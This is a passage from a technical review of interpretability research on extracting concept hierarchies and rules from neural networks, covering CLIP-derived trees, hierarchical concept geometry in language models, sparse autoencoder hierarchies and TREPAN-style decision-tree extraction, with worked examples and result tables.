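| Distance follows similarity of meaning | Distance determines which classes merge | Groups may reflect backgrounds or colours |
| Children lie evenly around their parent | The average can represent the parent | Pictures of outlying classes, such as frog, go down the wrong branch |
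| A point between two concepts stands for some concept | The average has something to name | The parent gets an arbitrary name |

Some of these assumptions hold only roughly. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that child classes generally do not lie evenly around their parent class. In their plots of CLIP's latent space, texts and pictures occupied separate regions.

*Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations* (2023) assumes that in a space that represents hierarchy well, general descriptions lie near a central root, specific ones farther out, and pictures at the ends of the branches. A path from a picture to the root should then pass increasingly general descriptions of the picture. In CLIP, this path often passed very few captions or none, and the paper concludes that CLIP captures hierarchy only to some extent. However, *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (Alper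 and Averbuch-Elor, 2024) found that models like CLIP do represent hierarchies of descriptions without being trained to, and that further training on text alone can improve how well they do so.

### The 2024 results

Keser and colleagues tested three versions of CLIP on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The largest version had an accuracy of 0.92 when it classified images by descending the tree and 0.95 without the tree. The smallest version's accuracy with the tree depended heavily on the wording of the labels. With bare class names, it scored 0.46 with the tree and 0.70 without it. With "a photo of a" before each name, the scores were 0.67 and 0.69. One of the smallest version's less accurate trees first separated out vehicles and then classified the object as "meat" or not.

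Keser and colleagues also tested CLIP against outside hierarchies by adding each class's parents to its label, as in "animal, pet, cat". With parents from WordNet, the largest version's accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.52. Accuracy was 0.54 with parents from GPT-4 and 0.92 with parents from CLIP's own extracted tree. CLIP mostly misclassified the classes whose added parents included technical terms such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", and they conclude that CLIP's knowledge is inconsistent with those parts of the hierarchy or doesn't include them. Accuracy may instead have fallen because such labels are unlike the captions CLIP learned from. Testing equally long labels with irrelevant words would help distinguish the two explanations.

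Keser and colleagues present these results as preliminary. They chose the clustering settings by comparing many combinations but did not cross-validate the results. They also warn that accuracy is only a proxy for agreement between the tree and the network. A tree that is right on 92% of pictures and a network that is right on 95% disagree on at least 3% of them, and on 13% if they make their mistakes on different pictures.

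### Thirteen models and up to a thousand classes

Schwalbe and colleagues tested 13 models: nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and the similar models ALIGN and FLAVA. They used four collections of pictures and built the leaf embeddings from pictures, texts or both, which made 156 combinations. The table gives averages over the models and the kinds of leaf embedding. The last column shows the average share of the correct path from root to leaf that a descent followed before going wrong.

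| Pictures | Classes | Direct accuracy | Tree accuracy | Faithfulness | Correct share of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87% | 82% | 94% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| CUB (bird species) | 200 | 49% | 22% | 37% | 36% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68% | 18% | 26% | 39% |

On ImageNet, the tree keeps about a quarter of the network's accuracy, so the high faithfulness reported in 2024 seems to depend on having only ten classes.

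Depth explains part of the drop. A balanced tree with two branches at each node needs only ten levels for a thousand leaves, but the deepest leaf in the ImageNet trees was at level 51 on average. If a descent chose correctly 97.4% of the time at every node, independently of earlier choices, it would reach the correct leaf at level 51 only 26% of the time. Most leaves are shallower, so the real error rate per decision is probably higher than 2.6%, but even a fairly good tree would misclassify many pictures because of its depth.

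### Trees from pictures and trees from words

The kind of leaf embedding made a large difference. In the next table, "picture leaves" are averages over training pictures of a class, and "text leaves" are averages over descriptions of it. The pictures to classify are new in both cases. Schwalbe and colleagues call direct classification "zero-shot" with either kind of leaf, although picture leaves are made from examples of the classes.

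| Pictures | Direct accuracy, picture leaves | Direct accuracy, text leaves | Faithfulness, picture leaves | Faithfulness, text leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66% | 56% | 61% | 36% |
| CUB | 75% | 4% | 56% | 25% |
| ImageNet | 69% | 63% | 38% | 6% |

Schwalbe and colleagues report that picture leaves were on average 22 percentage points better than text leaves. For direct accuracy, most of the difference comes from the bird species, which the models could hardly recognize from descriptions. On the other three collections, the accuracy gap was 5 to 10 points. The gap in faithfulness is more general and grows with the number of classes. One likely reason is that descending a hierarchy with text leaves involves comparing picture embeddings with averages of text embeddings, which lie in a different region of the latent space.

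The trees themselves also differed. Schwalbe and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn a model's picture tree into its text tree, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (delete everything and rebuild). The averages for the 13 models were between 0.56 and 0.65, while two random trees over a thousand leaves are about 0.54 apart, so by this measure a model's two trees are no more alike than random ones. But the measure is strict, because it compares the exact shape of trees in which every parent must have two children. If three classes are about equally similar, a tiny difference can determine which two merge first.

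### Agreement with human ontologies

To measure plausibility, Schwalbe and colleagues compared the trees with three large general ontologies, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. Their consistency score starts by matching each parent in the extracted tree to the most specific concept in the ontology that covers all the leaves below it. For cat and dog, this could be "mammal". For each edge from a parent to a child, δ is the number of steps down the ontology from the parent's concept to the child's, and the edge scores

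S = min(1, 1 / (0.5 × δ)),

or 0 if no downward path exists. From "animal" through "mammal" to "canine" is two steps, so that edge scores min(1, 1/1) = 1. An edge that spans four steps scores 0.5. The tree's score is the average over its edges.

Text leaves scored higher than picture leaves by 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.032. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it does not hold in every case. On Yago, text leaves scored higher for CIFAR-100 (0.757 against 0.713), but picture leaves scored higher for bird species (0.871 against 0.824).

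High scores are also hard to interpret. All the leaves below a child are also below its parent, so in a tree-shaped ontology the parent's concept must be above the child's or identical to it, and no edge can score 0. With an ontology that divides objects into animals and vehicles, and animals into mammals and amphibians, the correct tree over the five example classes scores 1. Swapping dog and truck, so that cat is grouped with truck and dog with ship, lowers the score only to 0.875, assuming that a distance of zero gets the full score. Schwalbe and colleagues give an example in which the edge from "canine" to "equine" scores 0, but that requires comparing the names of the nodes instead of the leaves below them. The 13 models averaged between 0.86 and 0.89 on SUMO and OpenCyc and between 0.77 and 0.79 on Yago. Without the scores of random trees for comparison, these figures don't show that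 the hierarchies are plausible.

Across the 156 combinations, consistency was negatively correlated with both direct accuracy and faithfulness:

| | SUMO | OpenCyc | Yago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of consistency with direct accuracy | −0.46 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Correlation of consistency with faithfulness | −0.63 | −0.18 | −0.61 |

Schwalbe and colleagues see a trade-off between telling classes apart and organizing them as people do. This is possible because a network can separate cats from dogs by details unrelated to what mammals have in common. But the correlations combine all four image datasets, and the bird species dataset alone could produce much of the effect. With text leaves, it had an accuracy of 4% and a consistency of 0.98 on SUMO and OpenCyc, perhaps because any group of birds is still a group of birds. When models are compared, however, the most accurate one, a version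 of SigLIP, also had the highest average consistency on SUMO and Yago. With an alternative consistency score, the correlation with accuracy stayed negative for SUMO and OpenCyc but became positive for Yago (0.39).

### Stopping early and changing the hierarchy

Once the descent takes a wrong branch, it can only end at a wrong leaf. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore let it stop at a parent when none of the children is similar enough to the picture. They set the threshold at each node so that about 99% of the similarities for training pictures were above it. If the root's threshold in the example corresponded to 35°, the picture at 70° would stop at the root, because the closest child, vehicles, is 37.5° away.

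They measured how far the answer was from the last correct node, the point where a full descent takes its first wrong turn. On ImageNet, early stopping reduced this distance, scaled to the size of the tree, from 0.227 to 0.178 for picture leaves and from 0.104 to 0.035 for text leaves, because it kept some pictures from going deeper into a wrong branch. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference. The broader answers were also no closer to the true class in SUMO, a human classification. The average distance there on ImageNet was 4.4 steps with early stopping and 4.0 without.

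The same paper also tests a way to change a network's hierarchy after training. A program called UMAP moves the embeddings of 2,500 training pictures to bring the distances between classes closer to those in a target tree, while partly preserving the original distances. A small neural network then learns to make the same change to any embedding. The researchers tried three targets on CIFAR-10: the original tree with two classes swapped, the tree from the model's text leaves, and the closest valid tree in SUMO. The table shows the fraction of the original distance to the target that remained, so 0 is a complete match and 1 is no improvement.

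| Model | Two classes swapped | Text tree | Closest SUMO tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| CLIP (largest version) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| FLAVA | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| SigLIP | 0.72 | 1.06 | 0.89 |

Apart from FLAVA's match with its own text tree, the changes went less than halfway. They also reduced direct accuracy in the swapping task, by 9 to 14 percentage points with picture leaves and by 17 to 21 points with text leaves. Schwalbe and colleagues consider the loss moderate and take it as further evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and matching a chosen hierarchy. The method may also contribute to the loss, because it moves whole classes at once and has only 2,500 pictures to learn from.

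### What low faithfulness rules out

When descent fails on ImageNet, the tree may be wrong, the parents' embeddings may be wrong, or the network may have no hierarchy to find. The faithfulness ratio can't distinguish between these causes. If each node sent a picture to the branch containing its nearest leaf, instead of the branch with the nearest average, the picture would always end at its nearest leaf, and faithfulness would be perfect for any tree, including a random one. The ratio therefore depends on how the method represents parents at least as much as on which classes it groups.

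Wan and colleagues note that when a parent's vector is the plain average of its leaves' vectors, its score for a picture is the average of the leaves' scores. Weak matches with some leaves can therefore outweigh a strong match with another. In the example, the picture at 70° has a cosine similarity of 0.91 to frog, but only 0.64 to dog and 0.50 to cat, so animals average 0.68. Truck and ship have 0.87 and 0.71, so vehicles score higher, with an average of 0.79, even though the best single match is an animal. The larger and more varied a class is, the less well its average represents its outlying members.

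An experiment by Wan and colleagues helps to separate the possible causes. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and again with an added penalty for wrong decisions in the tree. They also compared hard descent, which follows one branch at each node, with soft descent, which calculates a probability for every branch, multiplies the probabilities along each path and chooses the leaf with the highest product.

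| Training | Accuracy without the tree | Hard descent | Soft descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| With the tree penalty | 77.0% | 74.3% | 77.1% |

Soft descent recovered only about 4 of the 18 points that the ordinary network lost, so early commitment was a minor cause of the loss. After training with the penalty, averaged parents worked about as well as direct classification. Averaging can therefore represent parent classes when a network has learned to arrange its classes around them, but ordinary training did not produce that arrangement. These networks were classifiers, unlike models such as CLIP, which learn from captions that may mention broader classes.

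Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* that CLIP does have hierarchical order. They tested WordNet's hierarchy without any descent. A parent should be closer to its own descendants than to concepts on other branches, so for each parent they counted how many concepts from other branches were closer to it than its more distant descendants were, with some allowance for outliers. They ran this test on the ImageNet classes, then repeated it with the hierarchy shuffled.

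| Embeddings of pictures | Violations, WordNet | Violations, shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained CLIP | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Untrained CLIP | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Trained CLIP fits WordNet far better than chance. Some of the order is already in the pixels, perhaps because related things have similar colours and surroundings, so a sensible-looking tree does not come entirely from what the network has learned. Text embeddings fit the hierarchy only after training. With a thousand classes, even a 3% error rate means about thirty misplaced concepts for an average parent. A network can have this kind of order and still put most pictures on a wrong branch at some level of a deep tree.

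Nguyen and colleagues also give a reason to expect something like averaging. The caption of a Labrador picture may mention a Labrador, a dog or an animal, so training pulls the embedding of the word "dog" towards pictures of all kinds of dog. In a simplified model with fixed picture embeddings, they prove that the best text embedding for a parent points towards the average of the pictures below it, measured from the root of the hierarchy. The clustering method's average differs because it doesn't subtract the root and gives each direct child the same weight.

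So low faithfulness counts against the statements that the method extracts, but it does not show that CLIP lacks a hierarchy. The picture at 70° is a frog by the rule for leaves and a vehicle by the rule for parents, so it is a counterexample to "every frog is an animal" as the method defines those words. An investigator could instead define "animal" as anything whose nearest leaf is in the animal group, which would make the statement true of every picture. But "every frog is a vehicle" would be just as true if the investigator had put frog in the vehicle group. The statement is informative only if the investigator can find a representation of "animal" independently of the leaves, and the average of the leaves is only a guess at that representation.

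## Class hierarchies read from feature directions and joint activity

A network's representation of "animal" could be the average of the leaf classes, a direction that makes every animal word more likely to the same degree, or a sparse autoencoder feature that is active on all kinds of animal. Either of the last two could show which of two concepts includes the other.

### Parents and children at right angles

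Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive a geometry of class inclusion from what a concept's vector should do to a language model's output. They look only at the last step of the computation. By then the model has turned the text so far into one vector ℓ, and every word y in its vocabulary has a fixed vector g(y). The probability that y comes next is

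P(y | ℓ) = exp(ℓ · g(y)) / Σ exp(ℓ · g(y′)),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A vector v_animal represents "animal" if adding it to ℓ makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. In particular, it shouldn't make "dog" more likely relative to "eagle", since both are animals. The right angle follows from this requirement:

1. Adding αv_animal to ℓ multiplies the odds of "dog" against "eagle" by exp(αv_animal · (g(dog) − g(eagle))). The odds stay the same only if v_animal has the same dot product with both words, and therefore with every animal word.
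2. With a suitable choice of origin, the dot product with every other word is zero.
3. Park and colleagues set the length of v_animal so that its dot product with an animal word equals its own squared length. Every animal word then has the same component along v_animal, and that component is as long as v_animal itself.
4. They prove that the vector for any narrower class has this component too. So v_mammal is v_animal plus a part at right angles to it:

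v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0.

In the same way, v_cat is v_mammal plus a vector at right angles to it. In three dimensions, animal could be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1.5, 0) and cat (2, 1.5, 1). If bird is (2, −1, 0), moving from mammal to bird changes only the second number, so it changes the kind of animal without making the output less about animals. Adding half of v_animal to ℓ multiplies the odds of any animal word against any non-animal word by e², or about 7.4, and doesn't change the odds between two animal words.

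This geometry is asymmetric, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. The dot product of the mammal and animal vectors is 4. Dividing it by the squared length of the animal vector gives 1, so mammal counts fully as an animal. Dividing it by the squared length of the mammal vector gives only 0.64, so the reverse holds only partly.

To test whether such vectors exist, Park and colleagues took 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B. They estimated a vector v for each class from some of its words, then calculated v · g(y) / ‖v‖² for the class's remaining words and for random words. The theory predicts 1 for members of the class and 0 for other words. For the nouns, held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. Shuffling the word vectors removed the pattern. Results for Llama 3 8B were largely the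 same.

The method covers only the output layer and concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to study intermediate layers and longer names, such as "Babe Ruth", an instance of "baseball player".

### The same angles between invented classes

Park and colleagues whiten the word vectors before measuring angles. They subtract the average vector, then rescale the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. This doesn't affect the model's predictions, because they apply the opposite change to ℓ. But it also pushes the vectors towards right angles with one another, whatever the words mean.

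*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same code still produces right angles on inputs that should give a different result. Joy was at right angles to sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Five categories filled with random objects also gave right angles, as did the animal classes when random numbers replaced Gemma's trained word vectors.

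A small example from the same post shows why. Suppose that a vocabulary has six words, a to f, and that whitening has put each on its own axis. Declare a, b and c to be "bleggs", and a alone to be a "lant". With the lengths that Park and colleagues require, the vectors are

blegg: (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0),  lant: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The dot product of lant and blegg is ⅓, equal to the squared length of blegg, so lant minus blegg is at right angles to blegg. (The post adds the three word vectors instead of averaging them, which gives blegg the wrong length, but its argument still holds with the average.) The same calculation works for any list of words inside a longer list. The right angle therefore results from how the investigator nested the lists, and it would appear even if the model had never learned anything about bleggs.

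Gemma has about 256,000 words and word fragments but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all their vectors exactly perpendicular. It can still come close, since two random vectors in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

This criticism weakens the evidence from angles more than the evidence from held-out words. The members of an invented class have no direction in common, so a vector estimated from half of them would not give the other half values near 1, and the shuffled control confirms this. Gemma seems to have a readable vector for most of the WordNet classes, but the right angles between those vectors don't show that it relates the classes as WordNet does.

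### A hierarchy from words that appear together

There is better evidence of hierarchy in the same word vectors, although it may have a simple origin. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet also appear near each other in text more often. In their example, organisms divide into plants (flower, tree) and animals (bird, fish). Bird and fish are two steps apart in this tree, and bird and tree are four steps apart. Nava and Wyart fit the association between words d steps apart with the curve

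f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d),

which gives 0.17 at two steps and 0.01 at four.

In word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, such associations determine the vectors. Nava and Wyart prove that the main differences among the vectors should separate the broadest branches first and finer ones later. For example, among the four most specific words, a pattern that separates plants from animals has a variance of f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) = 2.11, while a pattern that separates bird from fish has f(0) − f(2) = 1.80. The association between bird and fish contributes to this gap by strengthening the first pattern and weakening the second.

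Nava and Wyart found that the word vectors of both word2vec and Gemma separate plants from animals before birds from fish. Random vectors would not be expected to show this order, so the result is not just an effect of high dimension. But word2vec shows it without any procedure for applying "every bird is an animal". Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is real but need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

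### An edge from counts

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is either active or inactive on a given input, which allows a test closer to the logical form of a simple assumption. If feature c is active only when feature p is, the investigator treats p as the parent of c.

Suppose that among 10,000 pictures, "tennis" is active on 1,000, "tennis racket" on 200, and both on 190. Then

P(tennis | racket) = 190 / 200 = 0.95,  P(racket | tennis) = 190 / 1,000 = 0.19.

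With a threshold of 0.9, "tennis" becomes the parent of "tennis racket", not the reverse. The ten pictures with a racket but no tennis are possible counterexamples that the investigator can look at.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) combines this threshold with a rule from Wittenmayer and colleagues that also weights each picture by the strength of the child concept. If "tennis racket" has an average strength of 2 on the 190 shared pictures and 5 on the other ten, the weighted share is 380 / 430 = 0.88, which is below the threshold, so there is no edge. The rule also allows a concept to have several parents. If "sport" is a parent of "tennis" and "tennis" is a parent of "tennis racket", a direct edge from "sport" to "tennis racket" is redundant, so Grandien and colleagues remove it.

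A feature that is active on 95% of pictures would be counted as a parent of almost any other feature. The method therefore deletes features whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary. It also deletes small isolated groups, which are usually noise.

Even a correct edge of this kind does not always represent class inclusion. For example, a tennis racket is not a kind of tennis, but the counts support the assumption that every picture with a tennis racket is a picture of tennis. This is an assumption about pictures rather than about the things in them. Grandien and colleagues accept both kinds of edge as long as the parent is more general than the child, so an investigator who wants only "is a kind of" edges has to separate them afterwards.

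### How a specific feature silences a general one

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, makes these counts unreliable. Autoencoders are trained to use few features, so a specific feature can replace a general one when both apply. For example, the "tennis" feature can be inactive whenever "tennis racket" is active.

Suppose a network encodes tennis along (1, 0) and rackets along (0, 1). A dictionary with those two directions describes the activation (1, 0.8) with strengths of 1 and 0.8, a total of 1.8. If the racket direction is tilted to (0.6, 0.8), so that it includes some tennis, the same activation has a racket strength of 1 and a tennis strength of only 0.4. The total is now 1.4, so the sparsity penalty favours the tilted dictionary. The table shows the tilted dictionary's strengths on four pictures.

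| Picture | Activation | Strength of "tennis racket" | Strength of "tennis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis without a racket | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Some sign of a racket | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.4 |
| A clear racket | (1, 1.2) | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| A very prominent racket | (1, 1.6) | about 1.9 | 0 |

The network represents tennis equally strongly in all four pictures, but the "tennis" feature activates less as the racket becomes clearer. In the last row it is inactive, which is the hard form of absorption that Chanin and colleagues described. Grandien and colleagues identify the weaker activation in the middle rows as a soft form, in which both features are active but the parent activates less when the child activates more. In a TopK autoencoder, turning "tennis" off frees one of the k places for another feature.

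With enough pictures like the last one, P(tennis | racket) falls below 0.9 and the edge disappears. The autoencoder causes this, but an investigator who took the features at face value would wrongly conclude that the network sometimes recognizes rackets without tennis.

### Designs meant to keep the parent active

Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent absorption by reconstructing the same activation several times. One version uses nested dictionaries. In Grandien and colleagues' configuration, the autoencoder reconstructs the activation from its first 96 features alone, then from its first 288, and so on up to all 6,144. If "tennis" is among the first 96 and "tennis racket" is not, the autoencoder must also use "tennis" for pictures of rackets when it reconstructs from the smallest dictionary. Another version uses the same dictionary for every reconstruction but raises the limit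 on active features from 64 to 128, 256 and then 6,144. With a higher limit, a general feature can be active alongside a specific one.

The hierarchical autoencoder H-SAE builds the tree into its architecture. In the same study, it had 361 general features, each with its own set of 16 specific features. For each input, it selects 32 general features and one specific feature from each one's set. A specific feature can never be active without its general feature, so hard absorption can't occur. But the design doesn't require the specific feature to be a special case of the general one.

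Grandien and colleagues compared these three designs with an ordinary TopK autoencoder, EWG-SAE and MP-SAE. EWG-SAE divides its features into fixed groups with different sparsity penalties. MP-SAE selects features one at a time, choosing each to capture what the previous ones missed. The researchers trained all six on activations from three image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 (trained on pictures without text) and Gemma-4 E2B (a multimodal language model, read at layer 26 of 35). The pictures came from CC3M, a collection of captioned images. For CLIP and DINOv2, they built each hierarchy from 500,000 pictures and evaluated it on another 500,000. They used smaller sets for Gemma-4, where each picture provides 280 patches.

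### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

To compare the results without a human hierarchy as the standard, the study sets out seven requirements and a measure for each.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature stands for one recognizable concept | Average similarity of the pictures that activate it |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of edges on which the child's pictures are more alike than the parent's |
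| Siblings are related | Similarity between the average embeddings of their top pictures |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's activations on which the parent is active |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of joint activations on which this is true |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's activations with at least one active child |
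| Parent and child grow stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

The last four concern individual pictures, and the final one detects soft absorption. In the tennis example, the correlation over the three pictures with a racket is negative. Grandien and colleagues treat the comparisons of strength as averages, not as rules for every picture. A network can reasonably be more confident that a picture shows an egg than that the egg belongs to a chicken.

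The measure of generality is indirect, because a feature that responds to unrelated pictures counts as very general. But it works on a known case, ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, where children measured as more specific than their parents on 94% of edges, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Mostly two levels

The next table describes the hierarchies from CLIP, averaged over three seeds. All dictionaries had about 6,140 features.

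| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Edges | Greatest depth | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested limits | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 | 0 |

MP-SAE produced no hierarchy, probably because it chooses each feature to explain what earlier ones left unexplained, so its features rarely repeat one another's content. Of the others, only the Matryoshka autoencoder with nested limits put many features below the second level. The difference was smaller on DINOv2, where 16% of the Matryoshka autoencoder's features were below that level, compared with 12% for the ordinary TopK autoencoder.

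The extra depth may also be less useful than it seems. About 1,700 features of the nested-limits autoencoder on CLIP overlapped heavily with a sibling, meaning that more than half of the pictures that activated either feature activated both. Grandien and colleagues consider these features potentially redundant. Most of the overlap was in the lower levels, where parents and children also differed little in generality.

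The ordinary TopK autoencoder did well on the order of generality and the similarity of siblings, so its features can form a sensible hierarchy even though it isn't trained to produce one. It did poorly on the measures that compare strengths, and its parent features were rarely active together with a child. EWG-SAE was no better. Nested dictionaries reduced absorption, but mainly by producing vague features in no clear order of generality. Nested limits performed best overall. Every design still had soft absorption and many groups in which the parent weakened as its children grew stronger.

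H-SAE's design guarantees that children imply their parents, but almost none of its children were more specific than their parents, a far worse result than chance. The examples suggest that this happened because the children were incoherent, not because the tree was upside down. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, a recognizable concept, but its children had no clear connection to it, and the pictures that most activated one of them had nothing obvious in common.

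In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) report better results with a similar design, in which specific features are again active only when their parent is. On synthetic pictures of kitchens, their autoencoder discovered ingredients such as apples and, below them, variants such as red apples. They then measured the performance of a model trained on the discovered concepts by ROC-AUC, the chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. The model averaged 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

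This result is compatible with H-SAE's failure because the conditions were much easier. Hill and colleagues split embeddings from a network that had already learned the broader concepts from human labels. They also evaluated only discoveries that matched an expected human concept with a ROC-AUC above 0.7, which would have excluded incoherent children like those in H-SAE.

### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the network

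An investigator can impose the content of a hierarchy or only its form. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) imposes the content by starting from an existing tree, such as WordNet's. The method represents each concept by its difference from its parent, so that "polar bear" minus "bear" might stand for white fur, and borrows the right-angle condition as an ideal for these embeddings. It then explains each picture by a path through the tree, such as animal, mammal, cat. It recovers the correct concepts more reliably than methods without a tree, but because the tree is supplied in advance, the method would use the same one for a network that grouped animals by background.

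H-SAE imposes the shape of the hierarchy, but the content at each position depends on the encoder. The hierarchy had the same 6,137 features and 5,776 edges on all three encoders, so those counts give no information about them. The incoherent children show that the shape alone can't produce meaningful concepts.

Hierarchies built after training, based on which features are active together, are less constrained in how they reflect the network's structure. The TopK hierarchy had 2,120 features on CLIP but only 833 on DINOv2. However, on CLIP alone, changing the autoencoder increased the maximum depth from two levels to almost six, so depth depends largely on the autoencoder. Grandien and colleagues attribute the main difficulties to how the autoencoders are trained, because the designs compared similarly on all three encoders. They suggest fixing the upper levels, leaving the lower ones free,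 and accepting less sparsity to get more consistent parents.

They also infer that training hardly affects the structure, because the hierarchies stay about the same size across seeds. This is weak evidence, since two runs can produce the same number of edges between different features. Many features in language models fail to recur across seeds, so a better test would match the features of the two runs and count the edges that appear in both.

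Some individual edges do reflect the network itself. In one of the CLIP hierarchies, a general "pool" feature has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables below it. The pictures look nothing alike, but the things they show share an English word, and CLIP learned from captions. The grouping may well be faithful to CLIP even though it is implausible as a description of the world.

Grandien and colleagues record only which features are active together, so we don't yet know whether CLIP uses the group. An investigator could remove the "pool" direction from the embeddings of both kinds of picture and check whether the pictures then match captions containing "pool" less well, while removing random directions makes no difference. They could also look for the same group in DINOv2, which was trained without captions. If the features are grouped because of the shared word, DINOv2 shouldn't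 have the group.

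## Rules that lead from concepts to conclusions

A complex assumption is a rule that combines concepts to reach another concept, such as "a long train that carries freight is a type B train". A class hierarchy can place "tennis racket" below "tennis", but it can't express such a rule. The rule's conditions often lie in earlier layers than its conclusion, and the final conclusion is the network's output. Researchers have looked for these rules from outside the network, by fitting them to its outputs, and from inside, by following the computation from one concept to the next.

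### Fitting a tree to a network's answers

The outside approach is older. In the mid-1990s, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik) introduced TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained network. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above some value. Each answer leads to another question or to a final class, so each path through the tree is an if-then rule.

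TREPAN uses the network only as a source of answers. It works as follows:

1. It labels every training example with the network's answer instead of the true one.
2. It chooses the place in the tree where another question could most improve agreement with the network.
3. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach that place, it invents more that would and asks the network to classify them.
4. It adds the question that best separates the network's answers, then returns to step 2 until the tree reaches a size limit or every remaining group has nearly uniform answers.

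For step 2, each place n in the tree gets the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A place that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. One that only 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN works on it first.

A question can also be whether at least m of n conditions hold. "At least two of a, b and c" is short for (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c). This form suits neural networks because a neuron also adds up evidence from several inputs.

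Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, with at most 15 questions per tree. The table compares its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
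| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees imitate the networks fairly well, but they connect inputs directly to outputs and leave out any concepts in between. They also need inputs that already have names, such as blood pressure, because a question about one pixel of a photograph would explain very little.

### Preferring general concepts

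Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, modified TREPAN to prefer questions about general concepts, which they expected people to understand more easily. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, looks up each input feature in an ontology. It then multiplies the feature's information gain, a measure of how well a question separates the network's answers, by

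log(n) / log(N).

Here N is the number of concepts that the ontology's statements can form, and n is the number of those at or below the feature, including an empty concept that is below all others. In a small loan ontology with N = 13, "entity" has n = 12 and keeps 97% of its gain, while "loan applicant" has n = 2 and keeps 27%. A feature missing from the ontology keeps none of its gain, so the tree can never use it.

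To test whether this helps, Confalonieri and colleagues gave 63 people trees about either loans or heart disease, without telling them which trees used an ontology. The participants were students and friends or acquaintances of the researchers.

| Task | Correct, TREPAN | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Mean time, TREPAN | Mean time, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
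| Judge a statement about what affects the decision | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find an action that would change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

On the first two tasks, the advantage remained after the researchers accounted for the trees' complexity. On the third task, the gain in accuracy was significant only for loans. All three tasks measure how well people use a tree, not how well they understand the network behind it.

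Agreement with the network hardly changed, falling from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease. Confalonieri and colleagues consider this a small loss in exchange for clearer trees. The loan ontology has no concepts for credit history or education, so the new trees could not split on either, and one of them split on gender first. These trees still matched the network almost as often as trees that could use every feature. Rules fitted from outside can therefore agree with the network's answers without showing which features it relies on.

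### Reading concepts and proving the answer

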